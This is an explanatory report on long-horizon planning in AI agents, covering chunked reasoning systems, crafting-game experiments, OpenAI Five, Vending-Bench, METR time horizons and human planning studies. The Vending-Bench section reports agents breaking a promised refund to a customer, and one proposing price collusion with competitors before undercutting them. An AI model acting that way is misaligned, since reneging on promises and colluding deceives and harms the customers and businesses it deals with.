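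The length of training examples can also affect when a model stops working on a task. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents trained to use a computer's command line on recordings of different lengths. The agent trained on the shortest recordings tended to give up too early. The one trained on the longest recovered best from setbacks but also kept changing work that was already good enough. On one task, it succeeded in three of eight attempts and took an average of 23 rounds of interaction, while an agent trained on recordings half as long succeeded in five of eight and took 13 rounds. A hospital agent trained on single days might similarly treat every evening as the end of the project. Software that restarts it each morning would fix that, but wouldn't make it better at planning.

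### Reading and reasoning in chunks

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. Several systems get around this limit by working on one chunk at a time and carrying a short summary forward.

In *MemAgent*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about long documents this way. The model has a window of about 8,000 tokens, which holds the question, a 5,000-token chunk of the document and a memory of 1,024 tokens. After reading each chunk, the model replaces the old memory with a new one, and at the end it answers from the memory alone. Training scores the final answer and applies that score to every memory update that led to it.

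*The Markovian Thinker* (2025) applies the idea to a model's own reasoning. The model reasons in chunks of, for example, 8,000 tokens. After each chunk, the software clears the context except for a short piece of text, such as the last few lines. With the usual design of language models, computation grows with the square of the context length, so reasoning for 80,000 tokens in ten chunks takes about a tenth of the computation needed to do it in one stretch. *InftyThink+* (2026) develops a similar method and describes it as separating the depth of reasoning from the length of the context.

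In *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the model instead writes a summary of one or two paragraphs after each chunk, discards the rest and attempts the problem again using the summary as a guide. The table compares its results with MemAgent's. HMMT and IMO-AnswerBench are sets of competition mathematics problems.

| System and test | Length in training | Longest test | Accuracy near training length | Accuracy at longest test |
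|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemAgent, 7 billion parameters | 60,000-token documents | 3.5 million tokens | 80% | 72% |
| MemAgent, 14 billion parameters | 60,000-token documents | 3.5 million tokens | 84% | 71% |
| Reasoning Cache, 4 billion parameters, HMMT | 16,000 tokens of reasoning | 512,000 tokens | 40% | nearly 70% |
| Reasoning Cache, 4 billion parameters, IMO-AnswerBench | 16,000 tokens of reasoning | 256,000 tokens | 41% | 58% |

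MemAgent's accuracy falls with length because longer documents make the task harder, whereas Reasoning Cache's rises because the problems stay the same and the model has more time to solve them. For comparison, a 14-billion-parameter model designed for a context window of a million tokens answered 60% of MemAgent's questions correctly at 7,000 tokens and none at 896,000.

Yu and colleagues describe their result as an extrapolation from a window of 8,000 tokens to documents of 3.5 million. But the training signal covered whole documents of 60,000 tokens, so each document counts as one episode in this report. The longest test was about 58 times the length of a training episode, or roughly 700 chunks instead of 12. That is still a large increase, and it is evidence against the claim that a system cannot usefully run for much longer than its training episodes.

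Unlike a project manager, MemAgent gets the question before it starts reading, so it can select the kind of fact to keep. The hospital agent has to write its notes before it is clear which facts will matter. It will record that it bought a trial licence only if it records everything or has already identified the kind of licence as something that could matter later. A test closer to planning would give the model the question only after it had read the document.

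Reasoning Cache relies on models often being better at improving on a summary of an earlier attempt than at solving a problem from scratch. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards only answers that arrive within a token limit, which encourages a model to stop near that limit. If the model continues past it, its text becomes unlike anything in its training, and it often repeats itself. Wu and colleagues report that earlier training methods extended useful reasoning to around three or four times the training length before the gains levelled off. With summaries, the model can reason in chunks that each stay within the length it was trained on.

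Much of the improvement required no new training. On HMMT, the original model scored 40% in the ordinary way and 57% when it worked with summaries for 192,000 tokens. Training it to use summaries raised the score at that length to 66%. This suggests that the software around the model accounted for nearly two-thirds of the gain, although Chen and colleagues list separating a model's contribution from that of its software as an open problem in this field. Very short summaries lowered accuracy, as did passing on the full text of the previous attempt. Chunks of 4,000 tokens were also too short, because nearly half of the attempts broke off before reaching an answer and left little worth summarizing.

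The extra time also helped with problems that had seemed beyond the model's reach. Wu and colleagues collected problems that the original model had failed in all 256 independent attempts. With summaries and 256,000 tokens per attempt, the original model solved 20% of them in at least one of 16 attempts, and the trained model solved nearly 35%. The trained model also improved on science problems, from 23% to 34%, although it had practised only on mathematics. *QED-Nano* (2026) uses the same method to train a small model to prove theorems, with reasoning that can extend to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

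Part of the training covered longer stretches of work than the limit of 16,000 tokens suggests. In each training round, the model worked through three chunks per problem and saved its summaries. In later rounds, it could start from a saved summary, so it practised on situations that arise only after many chunks, while each attempt stayed short. Chaining short predictions requires this arrangement. A developer could train the hospital agent the same way, by starting one-day episodes from the saved state of a project in its fifth month, if someone had already carried a project that far.

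These systems carry out more steps than they practised, but nothing requires them to look further ahead. In Reasoning Cache, each chunk is a new attempt at the whole problem, and training rewards each attempt separately. Wu and colleagues point out that rewarding attempts separately works if successive attempts make roughly steady progress. In mathematics, the model can drop a bad idea in the next chunk and lose only time, but the hospital agent cannot take back a careless remark to a nurse.

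This still relates indirectly to planning. A model with more time can examine a six-month plan more carefully before starting, for example by checking each month for missing permissions. And "summarize, then continue" works much the same way on the thirtieth chunk as on the third, which is the kind of repetition that Christiano's log-scale argument depends on. But planning in months requires similar summaries of events that have not happened yet, and this operation condenses only past ones.

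### Tasks that need a longer plan

Men, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, tested something closer to planning depth. Their model has to make a target item by combining materials according to recipes, as in a crafting game. It has to make some of the ingredients from others first, and the inventory also contains useless items. To choose a good first action, the model has to work backwards from the target, so longer tasks generally require deeper plans. The researchers trained it from scratch on text about invented recipes, so it could not have learned them from ordinary text.

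They varied the length of the training tasks and gave the model eight attempts at each test task. The table shows how often at least one attempt succeeded:

| Training tasks | 1–5 steps | 6–8 steps | 9–20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks only | 93% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Short tasks and 5% of the medium ones | 94% | 52% | 1% |
| All short and medium tasks and 5% of the long ones | 91% | 47% | 11% |
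| All short and medium tasks and 50% of the long ones | 99% | 90% | 79% |

The short tasks contained parts of the longer ones, but the model could not join those parts together. Among the language-model experiments, this failure is the clearest support for the short-episode argument. A small number of longer examples made a large difference, although the figures for long tasks need some caution. Men and colleagues report that adding the first 5% of long tasks raised success on long tasks from 0% to 11%, but that model had also trained on all the medium tasks, which gave 3% without any long ones. Adding the long tasks also cut the average success rate of single attempts at medium tasks from 88% to 42%, which suggests that results vary considerably between training runs.

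The steps in this experiment have no particular duration, so the experiment shows a failure to extend planning depth. A hospital agent that can plan an eight-hour working day in hourly steps has already practised planning to a depth of eight, which is more than its six monthly steps require. Men and colleagues' result is therefore evidence for a limit on the number of steps a model can plan, and abstract steps are a way to stay below it.

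The agent would also need to know what its monthly steps require and produce, just as the crafting model needs to know its recipes. Men and colleagues compared a model that predicted each action directly with one that first wrote out which ingredients each item needed and what each combination would produce. This written reasoning, which they treat as an internal world model, helped more on longer tasks. It raised the average success rate of single attempts from 90% to 99% on short tasks, by 39 percentage points on medium tasks and by 46 on long ones.

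### Separating the plan from its execution

When the hospital project fails, its monthly plan may have been wrong, or the agent may have carried out a good plan badly. With most agents, it is hard to tell which happened, because one model produces both the plan and the actions in a single stream of text. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that this also makes exploration inefficient and lets errors spread. Their system, HiMAC, first writes a blueprint for the task and then chooses actions to reach each goal in it.

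When the planner and executor are separate, researchers can find out which one causes a failure by giving the executor a correct blueprint, or by giving the planner's blueprint to a more reliable executor. The workflow experiment with the correct history was only a partial test of this kind, because the model still had to decide what came next and produce the right action, and a weakness in either skill could have caused its failures. In the crafting game, the model had already learned to carry out individual recipes, so its failures on longer tasks are stronger evidence of a planning problem.

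An agent that plans in abstract steps must also decide where each step ends. *Act More, Decide Less* (2026) trained language-model agents to send sequences of actions of varying length instead of single actions. Standard reinforcement learning did not produce useful sequences, and the main difficulty was learning where to end them. SPACE, a method designed for this, improved success by 7% to 31% and reduced the number of decisions by 7% to 79% in simulated household and science tasks. The agents learned how long to make each step, which designers had chosen for the planners in the previous experiments. They could learn this because they saw the results of a sequence within the same episode, which would not happen with a four-week hospital trial.

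Men and colleagues distinguish *planning patterns*, general ways of working through a task, from *planning knowledge*, specific facts such as recipes. They tried to improve both after the initial training. In one method, on-policy distillation, a teacher model judges every token of the student model's attempts. With a good teacher, this improved planning patterns over a wider range of task lengths than ordinary reinforcement learning did. But when the teacher used recipes the student had never learned, distillation could damage the student's existing knowledge without fully teaching it the new recipes. Men and colleagues attribute this to the later training changing the model too little to replace what it learned before.

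If larger models behave similarly, short episodes of reinforcement learning could teach the hospital agent to order its steps and check what each one needs. The agent would still have to get most of its knowledge about a month of hiring from its earlier training on text, or from documents it reads during the project. This evidence comes from a small model in an artificial world, so it is suggestive at best.

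The quality of the training text may matter more for long plans than for short ones. When Men and colleagues trained a model on a mix of four types of good solution and eight types of poor one, it kept some of its ability on short tasks but almost never completed medium or long ones. Real accounts of hospital projects also describe many bad decisions, but they often identify them as mistakes, which teaches a reader more than a set of poor examples to imitate would.

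None of these results directly measures how much a pretrained planner's forecasts a month ahead depend on what people have written. Researchers could test this by giving a planner two projects with steps of equal length, one built around hiring and the other around a procedure invented for the experiment. They would describe the procedure's rules but not how it usually turns out after a month. If the planner did well only on the hiring project, its knowledge of long steps would probably have come from text. If it did equally well on both, it would have inferred the results after a month from the rules.

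## Observations of agents that act over long periods

An agent that runs for a long time can leave a record of whether it made a long-term plan and kept to it. If the hospital agent notes on its first day that the trial will start in month four, then prepares the trial on schedule and turns down work that would delay it, the plan has probably guided its behaviour, though a good result alone would be much weaker evidence of this.

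Even a complete record rarely shows where the ability came from. The agent might have practised on long episodes, read about similar projects or chained short predictions, and its behaviour could look the same in all three cases. Developers of commercial language models rarely publish the length of their training episodes, so outsiders have only rough estimates like Shah's. OpenAI Five, the *Dota 2* system that Gwern mentions, is old but unusually informative, because its developers published nearly all the relevant timescales.

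### OpenAI Five and the item that expires

In *Dota 2*, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how OpenAI trained a system that beat the world champions in April 2019. It learned by playing against current and earlier versions of itself. It chose only primitive actions, such as moving or attacking, and had no options or separate planner. Its training involved several different lengths of time:

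| Quantity | Timesteps | Game time |
|---|---|---|
| One action | 1 | 0.133 seconds |
| Gradient window | 16 | 2.1 seconds |
| Segment of play sent for training | 256 | 34 seconds |
| Discount horizon at the start of training | 450 | 1 minute |
| Discount horizon at the end of training | 6,300 | 14 minutes |
| Whole match | about 20,000 | about 45 minutes |

The network's memory lasted for the whole match, but a training update could trace the effects of stored information back only a limited time, called the *gradient window*. This window was shorter than a minute, so training could not directly reward the network for storing information that became useful a minute later.

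The *discount horizon* H measures how much later rewards count. If T is the duration of a timestep and γ the discount factor,

$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma}$$

A reward that is one horizon away keeps about 37% of its value.

Gwern was impressed that a system with a training horizon of about a minute had learned to fight Roshan, the most powerful monster in the game. The whole team spends time and loses health in the fight. The reward is the Aegis, an item that brings one hero back to life, and in Gwern's account it helps only when that hero dies 20 or 30 minutes later.

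The Aegis doesn't last that long. Valve, which makes the game, shortened its duration from ten minutes to six in a *Product Update* (2012). The video game site Giant Bomb gives five minutes for a version from 2014, and Hotspawn's *Ultimate Dota 2 Roshan Guide* gives the same limit. A benefit five minutes away keeps 70% of its value with the final discount horizon of 14 minutes, but would keep less than 1% with a horizon of one minute. Gwern's surprise would be justified if the horizon had stayed that short.

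The developers also rewarded the team directly for picking up the Aegis. This reward started at 5 points, the same as for winning the match, but every reward except the one for the final result shrank as the match went on. After 20 minutes, the Aegis was still worth 1.8 points. The developers varied Roshan's health during training so that even weak teams sometimes killed him and discovered the reward. The system could therefore have learned to fight Roshan without ever connecting the fight with a later death.

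Other tests provide better evidence that training assigned credit over long periods. Berner and colleagues took an agent trained with a three-minute horizon and continued training it with other horizons. Longer horizons raised its win rate against the original agent by shrinking amounts, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes). They also trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch. Its horizon never exceeded six minutes, but it eventually beat the final version of OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games.

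In a smaller experiment, the agent received a reward only for the final result, with a horizon of one hour. It learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, but needed much more practice than an agent with intermediate rewards. It also seemed to play less effectively early in a match than in the fights near the end, probably because it is hard to work out which early actions contributed to a win. Discounting explains little of this difference, since a win 45 minutes away would still keep 47% of its value.

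### How credit crossed the 34-second segments

OpenAI Five could learn from consequences far outside a segment because it also learned a value estimate, a prediction of all the discounted reward still to come. In simplified form, the training target for the state at the start of a segment was

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{255} r_{256} + \gamma^{256}\, V(s_{256})$$

The first terms are the rewards the team received during the segment. The last term is the network's estimate of all later rewards. The final discount factor reduced this estimate to 96% of its value.

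A match contains about 80 segments. Over many matches, training passes information about wins back from later segments to earlier ones. If teams with the Aegis usually win their next fight, states where a team holds it get a higher value, and training then favours actions that lead to those states. The network doesn't have to represent the later fight when it attacks Roshan. Sutton and colleagues' method for learning about options from fragments uses the same principle.

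This explains most of OpenAI Five's apparent foresight without assuming an abstract plan. Changes in its style of play also fit the explanation. Early in training, it sought large fights and couldn't recover if it fell behind. Later it avoided fights when it was losing and gathered resources instead. A value estimate that rises with a team's resources would be enough to produce this change. People had scripted the order in which heroes bought most items, so that long-range part of the strategy didn't come from training.

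But the same method can teach a network to predict the outcome of a long stretch of play. Berner and colleagues had the network predict its chance of winning. Only the last segment of a match showed who had won, so in every other segment they trained the network to match its own prediction at the end of that segment. About 18 minutes into the first game against the world champions, the network predicted a 95% chance of winning, and it won after 38 minutes. A system trained on half-minute segments could thus confidently predict an outcome 20 minutes away, although it predicted only who would win, not how.

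Judging by its batch sizes, Rerun trained on about 7,000 years of game time, or roughly 80 million matches. Its training therefore included segments from every stage of a match, which chaining requires. No company could collect 80 million six-month hospital projects, so the hospital agent would need either a good simulator or another source of knowledge.

In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) looked for plans in the network's memory. They trained small separate networks to read the memory and predict events such as which enemy buildings each hero would help to destroy. These predictions were often right 30 to 90 seconds ahead, or about 14 to 42 times the gradient window. In one of two games against the champions, the predicted attack was about to succeed 55 seconds later. In the other, the small networks stopped predicting an attack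 when an enemy hero arrived to defend the building.

Raiman and colleagues interpret this as evidence of planning. It shows that the memory contained information about the team's next objectives, but the additional networks could also predict which buildings the team would lose to the enemy. OpenAI Five presumably didn't plan those losses, so an event can be predictable from the memory without the system intending it. Changing the memory and checking whether the heroes attacked a different building would be a stronger test. On the other hand, 90 seconds may understate how far ahead the network looked, because the predictions used a two-minute discount horizon and faded for more distant events.

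OpenAI Five is not a counterexample to the short-episode argument as defined here. A match could affect training from beginning to end, so an episode lasted about 45 minutes. Nothing the system did required foresight beyond that. However, its training undermines a careless version of the argument. The system trained on 34-second segments with a two-second gradient window, and a developer who knew only this might have wrongly expected that it could not prepare for anything several minutes away.

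If the hospital agent's developers cut continuing projects into one-day pieces, they could make this mistake by treating each evening as the end of the episode. The last term of the target would then be zero, so later results wouldn't count. If training instead uses a value estimate at each cut, as OpenAI Five's did, a result in month six can gradually influence decisions in month one. The episode would then last six months, even if no piece of training data covered more than a day.

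### A simulated year of selling snacks

Language-model agents have run simulated businesses for much longer than 45 minutes, measured in simulated time. Vending-Bench, from the AI testing company Andon Labs, puts an agent in charge of a vending machine. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which lasts a simulated year. The agent chooses products, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays a daily fee. Some suppliers are dishonest, deliveries can be late or fail to arrive, and customers ask for refunds. The score is the agent's money at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

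An agent exchanges 3,000 to 6,000 messages in a run, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an online summary of the benchmark. If each message counts as one action, the agent takes about 8 to 16 actions per simulated day, or one every hour and a half to three hours. A simulated year of selling snacks therefore has fewer actions than one match of *Dota 2*, which has about 20,000.

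The agent begins with $500 and pays $2 a day, and it goes bankrupt after missing ten payments. An agent that did nothing would last about 260 days. To survive the year, it needs only a small income, but a high score takes much more:

| Model | Average money at the end of the year | Share of the human estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $3,591 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 | $5,478 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | 13% |
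| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, but this is not a measured result. The first three figures come from TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* and the last from Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The Claude Opus 5 result comes from a report about machines that competed with each other, so it may not be directly comparable with the others.

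These balances show that agents can keep a simple business going for a simulated year, but they are weak evidence of how far ahead the agents planned. An agent can work towards the year-end goal by checking the stock each morning and reordering whatever is running low. Demand varies with the season, so an agent could gain something by preparing for summer in spring, but it could also just order more cold drinks when it notices that they are selling faster.

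The behavior in the news reports also fits short-term reactions. TechRadar reports that Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar, then decided not to pay because every dollar mattered. In the August 2026 test, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that it and its competitors all keep to a minimum price, and soon sold below it. It may have planned from the start to undercut them once they had raised their prices, or it may have made the proposal sincerely and changed its mind when sales were slow. Unlike its final balance, the agent's private notes from before the price cut could help distinguish these explanations.

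Poor results don't necessarily mean poor planning either. Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and one reason, according to a post reproduced by Backlist, was its weakness against adversarial agents. An agent with a good plan for the year can still lose money on its first order if it believes a dishonest supplier.

The benchmark makes long plans easier to study because an agent has to write them down. The agent's context holds 69,000 tokens, about a thousandth of the 60 to 100 million that a model writes in a full run, and the software removes older text beyond that limit. A decision the agent makes in January can guide its actions in June only if it survives in notes, reminders, or something lasting like a supply contract.

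Researchers could use the simulation to test whether an agent's plans affect its earnings. They could let an agent run for three months, delete its notes about future plans but keep its records of stock, prices and suppliers, and compare its later earnings with those of an untouched copy. They could also test a simple program that reorders any product with less than two weeks' supply. If the program earned as much as the language model, the model's score would not be evidence that it plans months ahead. A more demanding version could include a supplier that gives large discounts in July to customers who have ordered steadily since January.

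### Real shops and who makes the plan

Agents have also run real shops in real time. Anthropic put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop because the economic usefulness of models depends partly on whether they can work for days or weeks without human help. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines run by agents in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. The agents decide what to stock and when, how much to charge and which suppliers to use. Customers send the agents requests through Slack, a workplace messaging service, and Andon Labs' staff may restock the machines or help with orders for a fee.

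In both cases, people set the overall direction. They chose the type of business and its location, and Anthropic told Claudius that it could sell more unusual things than snacks and drinks. The agents then made the commercial decisions. They had considerable freedom, but their work was more like running a branch than deciding what a company should do next year. A steady flow of customer requests also gives an agent plenty to do without a long plan. If someone asks for a particular drink on Monday, the agent can complete the request by ordering it on Tuesday.

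Whether a person or the agent did the planning matters for the short-episode argument. If a person writes the hospital agent's six monthly steps and the agent carries them out, the project can succeed even if the agent doesn't know what a month of hiring leads to. A report on a long project is therefore much more useful if it includes the original plan, its author's name and every later change. Human corrections count too, because a manager who says "talk to the nurses before you build any more" has supplied part of the plan.

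### What METR's hours measure

METR's time horizon is easy to mistake for a measure of how long an agent can work or how far ahead it plans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks (2025)* defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and records how long they take. For each model, it then fits a curve that can be written as

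$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here P(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which that chance is one half), and β controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a model might take about an hour to finish a task that takes a person four hours. The time horizon therefore doesn't measure how long an agent works or how far ahead it plans. METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. An agent could do this well by planning only one fix ahead, if it remembered what it had tried.

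METR excludes jobs that are long only because they repeat something short. For example, it counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long time horizon is therefore better evidence of coherent work than a large number of actions is, though coherent work doesn't always require a long plan.

Results for GPT-5 also suggest that length alone doesn't determine which tasks a model fails. Its time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If failures came only from random errors that build up over a long run, GPT-5 should succeed on some attempts at a task and fail on others. The tasks it always failed probably required something it could not do, whatever their length.

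In December 2025, METR published a horizon of about 4 hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimate of at least 16 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its current tasks include too few long ones to tell the strongest models apart. METR also leaves out some recent models, so its chart may not include the most capable ones.

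METR's measurements are reliable up to about 16 hours, roughly a tenth of a 167-hour working month. If the time horizon doubled every seven months, the long-run rate in the 2025 paper, it would take about two years to grow from 16 hours to 167. The same paper reports that growth may have sped up since 2024, which would shorten that time. But a 167-hour horizon on software tasks would not mean that a model could manage a hospital project for a month. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse when tasks are messier or when people judge the work as a whole.

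METR considers it risky to draw conclusions about horizons of months or years. Its tasks are all self-contained and none includes a multi-turn exchange with a human, whereas most work that takes people months involves other people. It is therefore unclear whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or do the whole job alone. With regular feedback, the manager could supply the long-range plan and the agent would only have to plan the next few weeks.

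## Experiments on how people plan

People often plan months or years ahead, but nobody does this by imagining every action in turn. In their review *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) report that brain recordings show a fast and a slow process for simulating future steps. The slow one, which is probably closer to what people experience as planning, takes about 0.8 seconds per step. At that speed, a person would need about 58 hours to simulate the hospital project's 259,000 one-minute steps once.

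People are the best-known example of planning far ahead in time using only a few steps. Experiments provide good evidence that people look only a few steps ahead and that they plan in larger steps when a task allows it, but much less evidence about how they know what a year-long step will lead to.

### Looking a few moves ahead

In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) measured how far ahead people plan in a version of tic-tac-toe. The board is four by nine squares, and the first player to get four pieces in a row wins. The researchers couldn't directly observe how far ahead a player was thinking, so they fitted a computer model of search to each player's moves. They defined the player's planning depth as the length of the best line of play that the model had explored.

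The fitted depth was four to six moves, and it grew slowly with practice. Among 30 people who played five sessions against a computer, it rose by about a quarter of a move per session. Among 1,000 users of a phone app, it rose by almost one move over a hundred games.

These numbers depend on the model, which correctly predicted 41% of players' moves in a separate experiment. A version that stopped searching once its choice was unlikely to change gave lower depths. Van Opheusden and colleagues also caution that the model plans later moves more loosely, so a depth of six doesn't mean six equally definite moves.

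The researchers attribute more of the players' improvement to overlooking fewer features of the board (46 of the 90 rating points gained between the first and last sessions) than to planning more deeply (36 points). In another test, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time they planned more deeply but played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more features.

If several hours of practice add only about one move to a plan, practice alone can't take anyone from planning six minutes ahead to six months ahead. Each step has to cover more time. Researchers already measure some plans in steps longer than a single move. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025), participants traced a path through a grid to collect gems, and the depth of a plan was the number of gems in it, however many grid moves lay between them.

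### Stations and lines

Balaguer, Spiers and colleagues (2016) tested whether people think in larger steps. In *Neural Mechanisms of Hierarchical Planning in a Virtual Subway Network*, they taught participants an invented subway map with four coloured lines. Two days later, the participants navigated the network in a brain scanner, choosing a direction at each station without seeing the map or the colours. A journey took 5.5 choices on average. The analysis covered 20 people.

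Travellers who keep a plan in mind station by station should take longer over each choice when more stations remain, while those who plan by line should take longer when more line changes remain. In a study of 20 people, response times rose with the number of line changes and with the distance a route doubled back. After accounting for both, the number of stations had no detectable effect, although a small effect could easily be missed with so few people. Activity in one part of the brain still rose with the number of stations as well as the number of lines, so people had not simply discarded the smaller steps.

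This is good evidence that the effort of following a plan can depend on the number of abstract steps rather than primitive ones. It is weaker evidence about making a plan, because Balaguer and colleagues measured responses during the journey and could not tell when participants had worked out the route. They had also explicitly taught participants the lines.

People can find such divisions without help. In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (2014), ten participants made deliveries in a simulated town. When the researchers asked them to mark every location on the shortest route, in any order, they tended to begin with the bottleneck that connected different parts of the town. *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning* (2026) describes another experiment, in which people choosing between two equally long routes preferred the one that crossed fewer boundaries between regions.

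In each case, participants had learned where the routes led, as a traveller knows which stations the blue line reaches. The hospital agent has no comparable knowledge of the results of a month of hiring.

### Choosing steps and reusing them

In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) studied where people divide a task. They analysed data from 806 people, who each spent about 17 minutes on one of 30 maps, each with eight locations. Participants first travelled between the locations, then named the one they would use as a subgoal on various trips.

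According to Correa and colleagues' theory, good subgoals keep both the route and the work of finding it short. The value of planning from location s to subgoal z is

$$R(s,z) = \sum_{\pi,t} P(\pi,t \mid s,z)\,\big(-|\pi| - t\big)$$

Here |π| is the length of route π, t is the computing time needed to find it, and P is the probability that the planning procedure produces π in time t. A detour through a familiar café can be worthwhile if it makes the rest of the route much easier to work out.

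This theory predicted people's choices better than two other theories of what an ideal planner would do. A simpler rule did even better. It picks the location that lies on the largest number of shortest routes between other locations. In the hospital project, this might be ethics approval, because almost every route to a hospital trial passes through it.

The evidence depends mainly on what people said about their subgoals, and the instructions had suggested setting some. When a trip had several equally short routes, people took one that passed through the subgoal they later named in 75% of cases. Choosing at random among those routes would have given 71%. The difference was statistically reliable but small.

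*Learning to Decompose* (2025) reports human-like subgoal preferences in neural networks that learned to travel through graphs, so such preferences may not require a human mind. But an agent would need information about whole hospital projects, from experience or from other people's accounts, to identify the milestones that most of them pass through.

Huys, Lally and colleagues (2015) studied how people simplify plans in *Interplay of approximate planning strategies*. Daniel et al. (2015) describe the task in a commentary, *How to divide and conquer the world one step at a time*. Participants planned three to five moves between locations. Most moves won or lost a small number of points, but three lost 70 and one won 140. Huys and colleagues gave no advice on how to plan, and found that people dropped sequences that began badly, broke long sequences into shorter ones, and reused solutions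 they had already worked out.

Dropping sequences saves effort but can make people miss the best plan. If a move that loses 70 leads to one that earns 140, the two moves together gain 70, but someone who stops planning at the loss will miss that gain.

Over time, participants in Huys and colleagues' experiment came to favour their own sequences of actions for reaching subgoals. The researchers call these sequences new "options", but the term fits imperfectly. *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* (2020) points out that an option responds to each new situation, whereas a memorized sequence may ignore what happens along the way. A person can make four familiar moves without looking, but hiring a team requires responding to events as they happen.

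Some long-range behaviour may not need a long plan. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a theory in which people search a few steps ahead and then rely on a learned sense of how good the resulting situation is. OpenAI Five's value estimate played a similar role. A student with no plan for the years after graduation might still finish a degree because qualifications have usually turned out to be useful.

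### Coarse plans and missed dates

Outside the laboratory, people have to predict what a long step will lead to, and they can sometimes do so without predicting its parts. *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* (2014) gives the example of a chess player who can judge the chance of beating an opponent quite accurately without being able to simulate the game. This judgement presumably draws on the results of complete games.

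People often judge their own projects badly even when they have completed similar ones. The *planning fallacy* is the tendency to believe that one's own project will go as planned while knowing that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were near the end of their honours theses when they would submit them. Two further studies covered shorter tasks:

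| Task | Predicted time | Actual time | Finished by the predicted time | Correlation between predicted and actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 days | 55.5 days | 30% | 0.77 |
| Academic tasks planned for the coming week | 5.8 days | 10.7 days | 37% | 0.36 |
| Other tasks planned for the coming week | 5.0 days | 9.2 days | 43% | 0.48 |
| School projects planned for the next two weeks | 6.0 days | 7.1 days | 44% | 0.81 |

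The average times leave out unfinished work, including four theses still not submitted two semesters later, so they probably understate the delays. Students also estimated when they would finish their theses if everything went as poorly as possible, and fewer than half finished by that date.

The thesis forecasts were still informative, because students who expected to need longer usually did. A planner whose forecasts are all too short by a similar proportion may still be able to tell which of two plans is faster. But the bias matters a lot if the hospital agent promises a ward that the trial will start in month four.

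People make these errors despite having relevant experience. In a classroom survey, students said they had finished about two-thirds of their earlier projects later than expected. Yet when others thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project, 71% of their thoughts were about how the work would go, 7% about relevant past experience and 3% about possible obstacles. In a later study, Buehler and colleagues told people to connect their past experience with the prediction, and the bias disappeared.

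An agent with experience of hundreds of month-long episodes might therefore still forecast badly if it ignored how they had turned out, while an agent without that experience might do better by looking up how long other hospital projects had taken. *Backward planning* cites evidence of the same bias in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks, so copying the plans people write would probably reproduce it.

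The thesis study covers about two months, and none of these experiments covers years. For longer periods, Buehler and colleagues cite well-known cases such as the Sydney Opera House. In 1957, planners expected to complete it in early 1963 for $7 million, but a scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. Such cases are not a random sample, and the supporters of a large project may deliberately underestimate its cost to get it approved. Still, the opera house was built, so a coarse plan can be wrong by ten years and lead to roughly the intended result if people keep revising and funding it.

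### How far the comparison with people goes

Nobody practises a whole career many times. A doctor who chooses a specialty at 25 has never spent forty years in it and will probably get only one attempt. This resembles the hospital agent's position and suggests that planning far ahead doesn't require repeated practice over the whole period.

The experiments give limited support to this comparison because they are so short. Kuperwajs and colleagues note that people learn most laboratory tasks quickly, and say it is an open question whether the results hold in less controlled settings. A journey in Balaguer and colleagues' subway task lasted about half a minute. Six months is about 500,000 times longer than that, but only about 180 times longer than the one day from which the hospital agent has to extrapolate. Using the subway result to explain how people plan careers therefore requires a larger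 extrapolation than the one in dispute.

People also have far more experience of long periods than the agent does. A 25-year-old has lived through 300 months without a reset and can still learn from a choice made at 15. By the definition used here, a human episode therefore lasts for decades, so someone who plans the next year is planning within one episode.

A closer human comparison would be a person whose memories lasted no longer than a day. Balaguer and colleagues cite research in which patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory, struggled to imagine the future steps of a task. This may mean that foresight depends on remembered experience, but the damage could also impair imagination directly.

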